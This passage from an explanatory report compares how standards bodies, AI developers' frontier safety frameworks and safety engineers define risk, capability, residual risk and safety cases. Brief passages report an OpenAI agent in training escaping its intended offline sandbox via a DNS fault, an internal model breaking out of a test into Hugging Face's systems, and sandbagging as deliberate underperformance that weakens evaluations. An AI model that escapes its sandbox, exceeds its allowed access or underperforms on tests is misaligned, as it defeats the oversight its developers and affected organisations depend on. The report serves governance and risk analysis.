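Three of the six experts on the second edition, Jesse Dunietz, Reva Schwartz and Elham Tabassi, worked at NIST, and Schwartz also co-wrote the guide to NIST's glossary. NIST was therefore collecting competing meanings in one project and choosing between them in another. Tabassi told a conference in late 2023 that a shared understanding of terms such as bias was difficult but very important, according to Defense One's *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development* (2023). The second edition gives no date for a third, and it is unclear whether the EU and the US continued the work after April 2024.

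### Incidents, hazards and lists of risks

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined several of the missing terms in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (May 2024). An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. If an intruder uses the bank's assistant to attack the payment system, the OECD would call this a hazard if staff stop the attack before it does harm, and an incident if the intruder empties customers' accounts.

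The OECD also graded incidents by severity. An incident that causes a death is a serious incident. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. These grades are the closest any of these official lists came to defining severe harm, but whether an incident counts as a disaster depends on who suffers the damage. A payment system failure that a large country could absorb might be a disaster for a small one.

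NIST's draft guidance on generative AI listed 12 risks. Murray, Schuett and four colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, objected that the list mixed different kinds of thing. Their *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* asked NIST to separate risks from "risk drivers", which make other risks worse, and from missing safeguards. In the draft, "information security" covered both a model that helps attackers, which they considered a risk, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which they attributed to a missing safeguard. They considered "value chain and component integration" a driver because badly sourced data does harm by making other risks worse.

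This mixing can distort a risk register. Suppose the bank expects one theft through its coding assistant every 25 years, costing 10 million, or 400,000 a year on average. Its register has one line for the assistant's ability to write exploits, another for unchecked code from suppliers and a third for a missing login check. If the bank enters 400,000 on each line because each could contribute to the theft, the register shows 1.2 million a year for a single event. It is better to enter the theft once and record the supplier code and the login check as factors that change its probability.

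Murray and colleagues also wanted NIST to specify which types and levels of harm the list covered, over what period and for whom. They asked NIST to give more prominence to two kinds of threshold, which the draft had combined in a single recommended action. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer would pause, while a risk threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable risk.

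However, their comment defined risk in yet another way, as a source of hazard that can lead directly to harm. In Guide 51's terms, that is a hazard, while NIST defines risk as a composite of probability and consequences. NIST kept "value chain and component integration" among the 12 risks in its final guidance of July 2024.

A month later Peter Slattery and colleagues released the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They extracted 777 risks from 43 existing classifications and sorted them by subject and by cause. The causal categories record whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. "Deployment" here means a point in time, unlike the bank's deployment context, which is a setting.

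The repository lets a risk officer check whether a register has overlooked a kind of harm that others have identified. It is less useful for deciding what to address first, because the original entries had no estimates of probability or severity. By the definition in Guide 51, the entries were hazards and possible harms, and someone still had to assess the risk they posed in a particular system.

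### Terms for advanced AI

The official lists offered little help in discussing models much more capable than those already in use. In a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas found 101 definitions of 69 terms used to discuss such models. The terms fall into four groups, which describe the form an advanced system would take, how people expect to build it, how it would change society, and particular critical capabilities. Writers often use newer terms such as "foundation model" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

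Maas did not try to choose the best definitions, because people need definitions for different purposes. Researchers building AI want to define their field and its goals, while those studying its effects need terms that cover the people and institutions around the technology. A regulator needs to know which systems a rule covers, but a court may then give a term such as "frontier AI" its ordinary meaning, which might differ from what specialists meant.

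A legal definition can also go out of date. In the 1990s, US export controls applied to "high-performance computers", starting at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials updated the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective. The Institute for Law & AI review calls this problem "governance misspecification", where a legal term no longer matches what the law was meant to control. A capability threshold for AI could fail in the same way if it relied on a test score that harmless models later reached, or if dangerous models caused harm through abilities the test did not measure.

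### What UK managers call it

The UK government commissioned DG Cities to find out which words businesses used. DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries and interviewed 30 leaders in finance, human resources, and connected and automated vehicles. The results came out in June 2024.

Only 10 per cent of respondents preferred the government's own term, "AI assurance", for the processes that ensure AI works and that people use it as intended. Thirty per cent preferred "AI governance", 20 per cent "AI quality assurance" and 13 per cent "AI risk management". One interviewee in finance found "AI assurance" too woolly and said "AI risk management" felt right for a bank, which already manages many other risks.

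Managers knew the techniques that resembled their existing work.

| Technique | Respondents familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model cards (short documents describing a model) | 37% |
| Red teaming | 35% |

Red teaming is routine for AI developers, so a bank manager could easily receive a red-teaming report without knowing what such a test involves. Respondents disagreed even about familiar words, with half thinking that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings. Some described an audit as formal work by an outside party, and testing as something a company could do itself.

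When DG Cities asked what made the terminology hard to understand, 31 per cent of respondents named the lack of international standardisation. Another 26 per cent each named the lack of clear definitions in the UK and limited understanding within their own organisations, and only 6 per cent saw no barriers. Interviewees broadly supported a tool for translating between terms. Half the respondents wanted it to include definitions, and 49 per cent wanted the terminology of standards, but they did not agree on a format. Some leaders worried that companies might treat any technique listed in an official tool as compulsory.

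The survey measured which labels people recognised and preferred, which is weak evidence that they meant the same thing by them. Among the 98 per cent who were familiar with risk assessment, one manager may start from the company's objectives and another from injuries to the public. The published results cover names for whole processes and techniques, and don't include definitions of capability, severe harm or residual risk. A sample of UK managers also can't show how AI safety researchers or foreign regulators use these words.

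In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that everyone was unlikely to adopt standard language in the near future. It was therefore developing a Terminology Tool for Responsible AI, which would define key terms from the UK and other jurisdictions and show how they relate to each other. The department had started work with NIST and the UK's National Physical Laboratory, and hoped that the tool would eventually serve as a global reference.

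The motive was partly commercial. DSIT estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK, and argued that differing terms made it harder for them to trade abroad. It noted that the UK uses the term "AI assurance" where NIST uses "AI risk management". A useful translation would have to show that the two terms only partly overlap. An assurance provider can give the bank evidence about the coding assistant, but the bank still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, which is part of risk management. It is unclear whether DSIT ever published the tool.

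## How AI developers built their safety policies around capability, 2023 to 2026

While officials compiled glossaries, the companies building the most capable models wrote their own rules for severe risks. METR, the research organisation that first proposed such rules, dates the idea to 2023 in its comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish something similar. By December 2025, twelve companies had such a policy.

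These developer safety frameworks cover only a few kinds of very large harm. They still matter to a bank that wants a coding assistant, because they influence what the developer tests, which safeguards come with the model and sometimes whether the bank can use it.

### From a threat to a decision

In most of the frameworks, the company promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, it will have certain safeguards in place before releasing that model. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, calls this an "if-then" structure. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

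Analysts start with a threat model, a scenario that describes the attackers, the tasks they would have to complete, and which of those tasks they would need help with. Analysts can build one by picking a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and asking how an AI model might help someone cause it. They can also start from what models can do and ask what damage could follow.

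The developer then sets a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along such a path. For an attack on payment systems, the threshold might be the ability to find an unknown flaw in well-protected software and write a working exploit without an expert's help.

Testers next check how close a model comes to a capability threshold. They give it tools, computing time and carefully written prompts, because weak testing would make the model look safer than it is. AI researchers call this elicitation, and it is easy to get wrong. Anthropic (2026) admits in a public history of its policy that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. A model can also improve between rounds of testing,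 so Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the real ones.

A model that reaches the threshold needs two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect its weights, because anyone who steals them can remove the trained refusals. Deployment measures, such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks, limit what users can do with the model. Someone in the company then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

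### Why capability became the stand-in for risk

To estimate a risk, an assessor needs to know how many people will attempt an attack, how many will succeed and how much damage they will do. Suppose a trial finds that 4 in 100 novices complete a difficult attack unaided and 14 in 100 complete it with a new model's help. The model adds 10 successes per 100 attempts, which means one extra successful attack a year if ten people attempt it and a hundred if a thousand do. A developer can measure this increase before release, but no trial can measure how many people will attempt the attack.

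Developers have to rely largely on expert opinion for this figure because they have few past failures to count and their models have no single intended use. The Forum adds that developers worry more about deliberate misuse, whereas aviation safety deals mostly with unintended failures. A capability threshold avoids these problems because a company can set it years before any model reaches it, and then prepare.

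Measurability also affects which harms the frameworks cover. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and now handles it through product rules. Google DeepMind kept a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. The two companies therefore address manipulation in different kinds of document.

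OpenAI also keeps a list of research categories for abilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. One is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Leaving it for later is awkward because sandbagging undermines the test results on which every threshold depends.

Even for the tracked capabilities, testing has become less decisive. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Capability was attractive as a stand-in because people could test it. That advantage shrinks when a model passes the available tests and experts have to argue about what the results mean.

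### The same five concepts at three developers

| Concept | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Four "capability or usage" thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | High and Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and AI research; lower Tracked Capability Levels for weapons and misalignment |
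| Deployment context | Part of the threshold for misaligned AI, which depends on what people let the model reach | Enters when OpenAI judges how likely severe harm is | "Scope of the deployment", which enters with residual risk |
| Severe harm | "Catastrophic risk", in its plain meaning | "Severe harm" | "Severe" harm, with a lower grade called "significant" |
| Safeguard | Risk mitigations | Safeguards | Security mitigations and deployment mitigations |
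| Residual risk | "Leftover risk" after mitigations | Residual risk, which an internal advisory group assesses | Risk that remains after all planned mitigations |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for cyberattack, but none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers it. Anthropic nevertheless restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because of the model's cyber abilities. A risk officer who assumed that the thresholds covered everything Anthropic worries about would miss the ability that matters most to a bank.

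### OpenAI's route from High capability to residual risk

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, limited development and release based on "risk levels", according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Its o1-preview model reached a "medium risk threshold" because it could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. This finding described what the model could do and didn't measure how likely anyone was to use it that way. The 2025 version of the framework more accurately calls its levels capability levels.

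A model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. Both levels require safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, because it could cause harm before it is released.

OpenAI uses two reports to decide whether to release a model. The Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold. The Safeguards Report, added in 2025, describes how the company designed its protections and checked that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews both reports and assesses the residual risk. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

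In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to evaluate how likely severe harm is "in the context of deployment", taking safeguards into account. This is close to risk as engineers understand it, but OpenAI estimates it only for models that have already crossed a capability threshold.

The test for release in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, judged this version clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, so the framework was not much of a commitment. The criticism is fair as far as the wording goes, because two advisory groups could read the same Safeguards Report, disagree about whether to release the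 model, and both claim to have applied the test.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. The assessment was preliminary, but OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. Given "the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

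For several weeks, OpenAI treated Astra as a possible Critical model without classifying it as one. That was sensible, because waiting for proof would have meant running a possibly dangerous model under weak protection. A shared vocabulary should therefore distinguish "we are applying Critical safeguards" from "the model is Critical", and a register should record which statement the developer made.

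### Inherent and residual risk at Google DeepMind

Of the three frameworks, Google DeepMind's is worded most like the documents of a bank's risk department. Version 3.0, from September 2025, had headings such as "Evaluating Mitigations". Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added a glossary and has separate headings for inherent risk assessment, risk mitigation, residual risk assessment and risk acceptance.

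In the inherent risk assessment, Google DeepMind compares the model's capabilities with the thresholds. If the model reaches none of them, the company deems the risk acceptable and can go ahead. If the model reaches one, the company develops safeguards and assesses the residual risk. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, the company also needs a safety case, which the glossary defines as an "assessable argument" that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not name, makes the decision.

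An auditor would recognise the headings but might be surprised by what falls under each. The bank's inherent risk depends on who uses the assistant and what it can access, whereas Google DeepMind's depends mainly on what the model can do. Google DeepMind considers the number of users, past misuse and other companies' models later, when it assesses residual risk.

As a result, residual risk can fall without any new safeguard. It falls if a developer releases a model to fifty trusted testers instead of the public. It also falls if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker protection, because attackers then gain little from Google's. Suppose Google's model could help attackers carry out ten extra attacks a year, and its safeguards stop eight, leaving a residual risk of two. If a competitor then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers can use it to carry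 out all ten. The residual risk from Google's model falls to roughly zero, even though the public now faces ten extra attacks a year instead of two.

The glossary defines residual risk as whatever remains "after all planned mitigation strategies have been implemented". By that definition, the rival's release should not affect residual risk, because it mitigates nothing, but the acceptance criteria still include it. Both figures are useful, but the smaller one, which takes the release into account, is a marginal risk. A bank that entered it in its register as residual risk would be recording the wrong quantity.

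For misuse, Google DeepMind requires the residual risk assessment only before external release. It regards background checks and access limits as enough protection against misuse by its own staff. For thresholds concerning AI research and misalignment, it also assesses high-risk internal uses, such as having a model build the company's security systems.

frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, called it an improvement overall but found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

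### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies came closest to a strict rule. Each capability threshold had a matching set of required safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels, and the company committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that unconditional commitment.

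Anthropic's policy now has two lists. One contains what the company plans to do regardless of other companies. The other is more demanding and recommends what the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow this second list only in certain circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers, so if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

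thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. The Centre for the Governance of AI was more forgiving. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considered it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice, though it left open whether the change would do good overall.

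The Risk Report, which Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, is the more important change for the vocabulary of risk. Earlier reports dealt separately with what a model could do and with the safeguards around it, but a Risk Report has to combine them. For each threat, it analyses the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision.

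Anthropic also distinguishes absolute risk from marginal risk. It must acknowledge a significant absolute risk in its Risk Reports even if its contribution to that risk is small. In the example of the ten attacks, Anthropic would have to report all ten as well as its own share. If the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

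The thresholds proved hard to define. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether the rate of AI progress has doubled and automation plausibly explains the doubling. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both extra computing power and better methods, a doubled rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this test would not be met if AI tools greatly accelerated research while other factors slowed it by as much. Of two equally capable models, one could therefore meet the test and the other not, for example because a chip shortage had slowed progress.

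### What the policies share, and levels that do not match

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies that existed in December 2025, before Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their 2026 changes.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
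| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, but only seven commit to testing a model's full capabilities. A threshold without such tests is weak, since a developer can keep a model's results below it by testing badly. The counts also show only whether a policy includes an element, so a vague sentence is treated the same as a detailed procedure.

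METR found that the most common threats in the policies were biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. The Forum found similar agreement among its members. It also described two kinds of threshold that usually work in sequence. An enabling capability threshold triggers closer assessment. An acceptable deployment threshold, which some call a residual risk threshold, then determines whether the company can release the model with its safeguards. The Forum states that crossing the capability threshold does not guarantee harm in the planned setting. Because both are called thresholds, a headline that a model has "crossed a threshold" may mean only that the model needs closer assessment.

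The level names are less consistent than the structure. METR's excerpts allow a direct comparison for biological and chemical weapons.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help people with a basic technical background create known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people |
| Microsoft, High | Help an expert with a novel threat, or a medium-skilled person with a known one |
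| Microsoft, Critical | Help an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or make a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Microsoft would rate a model Critical if it let almost anyone produce a known weapons agent, even if it contributed nothing new. OpenAI would rate the same model High rather than Critical, because it neither enables a new threat nor works without people. Google DeepMind would probably place it at its Critical Capability Level, the only severe level it has for such weapons. Meta's levels of moderate, high and critical describe risk in a proposed setting, so the same model could get one rating if offered through a controlled service and another if Meta published its weights.

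The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps users. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Microsoft compares it with the tools and information available now, including models that anyone can download. If novices succeed at a task 2 per cent of the time with 2021 tools, 10 per cent with today's downloadable models and 12 per cent with the new model, the new model makes them 6 times as likely to succeed by OpenAI's baseline and 1.2 times as likely by Microsoft's.

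The Forum described a drawback of each approach and left the choice open. A fixed baseline holds a careful company to an old standard while its competitors move ahead. A moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up. If every developer accepts any release that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by no more than 0.1 percentage points over what is already available, twenty releases can take it from 1 per cent to 3 per cent without any of them breaking the rule.

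### Where capability and risk come apart

Anthropic's first safety policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024 the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had originally chosen, did not call for those safeguards, so it made that level a checkpoint for further tests instead of a trigger for stronger safeguards. On that view, a model can gain the ability and score higher in the evaluation while the risk stays too low to require stronger protection.

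Anthropic made this judgement and had an interest in having fewer triggers, and nobody had measured the risk before or after the change. But Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in the same revision, so it was not simply loosening its rules. The original replication threshold had been a placeholder, set before the company had a clear idea of how replication would lead to harm.

Risk can also rise while capability stays the same, if a model gains access to more systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model runs in isolation. In internal deployment, employees use it for their own work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, OpenAI describes the move from research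 to internal deployment as a major change in risk (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

Access can also widen by accident. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a fault in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had meant to keep the agent offline. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A capability test could have shown that the agent was good at finding such faults, but not that its training environment had one.

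The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supports the same conclusion. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release. It did not have OpenAI's highest rating, Critical, which OpenAI first gave to a different model, Astra. Even so, it got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems through a software service that OpenAI had left within its reach. This single intrusion fell far short of the severe harm that the thresholds address.

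Suppose the bank's coding assistant attempts something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks and handles 1,000 tasks a day. While the assistant can only read code, none of these attempts can move money. If a manager lets it run commands on the payment system, the bank should expect a harmful attempt there about once every 100 days.

Some of the newer thresholds also depend on how a model is deployed or used. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", so a company can cross it by granting permissions. Despite its name, one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels depends on a model's use and the results. It applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates.

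OpenAI has proposed moving in the other direction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, much of which dated from 2023. An OpenAI essay at the end of November suggested basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company considers perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it isn't tied to any threat model, so the bank would learn nothing about exploits in particular from a threshold based on it. OpenAI also proposed that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which depends on the safeguards as well as the model's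 capability.

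## Safety engineers' objections to the AI field's use of their terms, 2023 to 2026

In their policies, AI developers borrowed several terms from safety engineering, including "safety case" and "residual risk". Some safety engineers supported this but complained that the developers had not adopted the methods that go with the terms.

The dispute began with the word "safety". In a March 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf argued that AI researchers were confusing safety with alignment. The dispute was still unsettled when she posted the paper to a public research archive in June 2026.

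### Doing what people want and still causing harm

Khlaaf quotes a definition of alignment as designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. In engineering, a requirement is a statement of what people want from a system, so Khlaaf classes alignment as one kind of requirement. Safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and a system can meet every requirement and still do harm.

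Her example is a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. A car that cuts in front of another driver to get there still meets this requirement. A separate safety requirement therefore forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if that would make anyone travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers arrive at such a rule by asking who could get hurt rather than where the passenger wants to go.

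The bank could have the same problem with its coding assistant. If a programmer asks whether a flaw in the payment software is real, the assistant might prove that it is by writing a working exploit. That does what the programmer wanted, but it also leaves the bank with an exploit on a laptop.

Khlaaf argues that even well-meant specifications lead to harms that nobody has explored, so someone still has to carry out a risk assessment. This is her response to an objection that an alignment researcher could raise, that people also value not being robbed or run over, so a fully aligned system would avoid both. Evidence from aviation gives her some support. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from engineers failing to check the software properly against its specification. They trace the failures to safety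 requirements that did not cover all the hazards. For example, in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

Khlaaf goes further and says alignment should not count as part of safety at all. That is right as a matter of definition, but developers can still use alignment methods as safeguards. If the bank's hazard analysis led to a rule that the assistant must not write exploits for live systems, the developer might enforce it by training the model to refuse. The rule would be a safety requirement because it came from a hazard, even though the training method came from alignment research.

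### Rating a hazard

Khlaaf also complains that AI papers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. She uses "hazard" for a condition that can lead to harm, and "risk" for the probability and severity of that harm. "Threat" is a security term for an undesirable event that could affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Engineers can treat a threat as a type of hazard when it might lead to harm outside the system.

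In her language-model example, the hazard is that the model's answers encode bias that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. She rates its severity "critical", because discrimination or incitement could injure several people, and its likelihood "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten.

Khlaaf leaves the two ratings for this example separate, but tables in her appendix show how to combine them. Critical severity is category 2 and occasional likelihood is category C, so the risk index is 2C. Another of her hazards, a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represents darker skin, has an index of 2B, meaning critical and probable. An assessor would normally deal with the 2B hazard first. The assessor then chooses mitigations and rates each hazard again. Khlaaf's template has one column for the index before mitigation and a second for the index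 afterwards, which records the residual risk.

The likelihood rating is hard to use because it has no stated period. If the range applies to each answer and the model gives 10,000 answers a day, the bank should expect between 10 and 1,000 biased answers daily. If the range applies to the product's whole life, the hazard will most likely never occur, which conflicts with Khlaaf's description of "occasional" as something that "will occur several times". Khlaaf says that estimating likelihoods for AI systems is an open problem outside the paper's scope.

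Severity labels also cause confusion. Khlaaf's top category, "catastrophic", includes a single death, whereas in the influential AI safety proposal that Feakins and colleagues discuss, the word applies only to thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. An engineer could therefore report a catastrophic hazard that an AI safety researcher would leave out of the assessment. Khlaaf's own tables also differ, with the two lowest categories called "major" and "minor" in one and "marginal" and "negligible" in the other.

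### The operational design domain

Makers of self-driving cars describe deployment context with an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend a system to work. A car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf proposed extending the idea to all AI systems, because most AI audits covered a model's general properties but not where people would use it.

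She set out five headings, with many subheadings. The bank could fill them in as follows.

| Heading | What the assessor records | The bank's coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Finance, specifically payment software |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, supervises or supplies data to the system, or is its subject | Programmers, code reviewers, customers whose details appear in test files |
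| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise | Training data, the model, its connection to the code store |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that could suffer more than others | Perhaps none, but the assessor still has to check |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Source code, customer data, money |

The assessor combines the headings to identify what could go wrong. For example, by considering the reviewers together with the connection to the code store, the assessor might identify the hazard that tired reviewers approve faulty repairs. An organisation that uses a general-purpose model for several jobs needs a separate assessment for each. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no test for vehicles in general.

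The scheme would have helped the bank more in 2023 than it does now. It has no separate heading for an AI system's permissions, such as whether the assistant can only read code or can also run commands, and these can change the risk more than any other part of the setting. Khlaaf encouraged organisations to add their own headings, so the bank could add one for permissions. "Vector" and "assets" describe where harm might start and what it might damage, so a completed domain already contains part of the hazard analysis as well as the deployment context.

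### The same words in different fields

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, warn that "safety", "security", "hazard", "confidence", "risk" and "model" have specific meanings that differ between communities. AI developers use "model" to mean the trained system, while engineers use it to mean a simplified description of how something works, such as a diagram of a reactor's cooling system. So when an engineer complains that a developer has no adequate model, the developer may understandably be puzzled.

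The ambiguity of "confidence" is easier to overlook. Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to state both how safe the system is and how sure the assessors are of that. For example, a team might be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, which means it expects one in twenty such estimates to be wrong. AI researchers also use "confidence" for the score a model gives to one of its own answers, but a high score does not show how far to trust the safety assessment.

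Attempts to separate safety from security have produced two incompatible rules. Khlaaf, like Bloomfield and Rushby, distinguishes them by the direction of the harm, so safety covers what the system does to its surroundings and security covers what the surroundings do to the system. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them by intent, so safety covers accidents and security covers deliberate attacks. Many, but not all, events at the bank fall into the same category under both rules.

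| Event | By direction of harm | By intent |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant deletes payment records by mistake | Safety | Safety |
| An intruder steals the model's weights | Security | Security |
| A thief tricks the assistant into writing an exploit and uses it on another bank | Safety | Security |
| Electrical noise corrupts the assistant's stored data | Security | Safety |

This matters in a bank with a safety team and a security team, because under either rule one team could assume that the other was handling the thief. Lin and colleagues' rule has a practical advantage because accidents and attacks need different defences. A simple checksum can detect when noise has altered a message, but an attacker can alter the message and recompute the checksum. The engineers' rule makes it harder to overlook victims outside the organisation. The bank could adopt either rule, as long as it wrote down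 which one it was using.

### Safety cases at release and over a whole life

AI researchers took up the safety case in 2024. In separate papers, Joshua Clymer and Marie Buhl, each with colleagues, cited its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then wrote templates and sketches of safety cases for AI. In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, replied that much of this work had left out the techniques responsible for that record. If they are right, the record gives no reason to expect safety cases for AI to work.

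Safety engineers' main complaint is about timing. Clymer and colleagues wrote about a "deployment window" and focused on the decision to release a model, but assurance engineers start a safety case when development starts and revise it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in test flights. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data, or avoiding a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

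Simple statistics support the engineers. If testers run 3,000 tasks that are typical of real use and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours as an example standard for critical systems. Testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years, to demonstrate that. Engineers therefore also need evidence about how they built the system. The calculation is invalid if the tests don't resemble real use, so even a modest claim depends on the deployment context.

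The difference is a matter of degree, because some of the AI papers mention development and post-release monitoring. Feakins and colleagues also make several narrower complaints.

| Proposal by AI researchers | Feakins and colleagues' objection |
|---|---|
| Turn safety case arguments into hard standards | Safety cases exist to let people argue from their own circumstances, which a fixed rule prevents |
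| Support the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence | The argument linking the evidence to the claim is missing |
| Write a "national security safety case" | Safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and they differ significantly |
| Review a "risk case" alongside the safety case | Risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them |
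| Write a separate safety case for the first stage of training | Decisions at one stage affect the others, so the case should cover them together |
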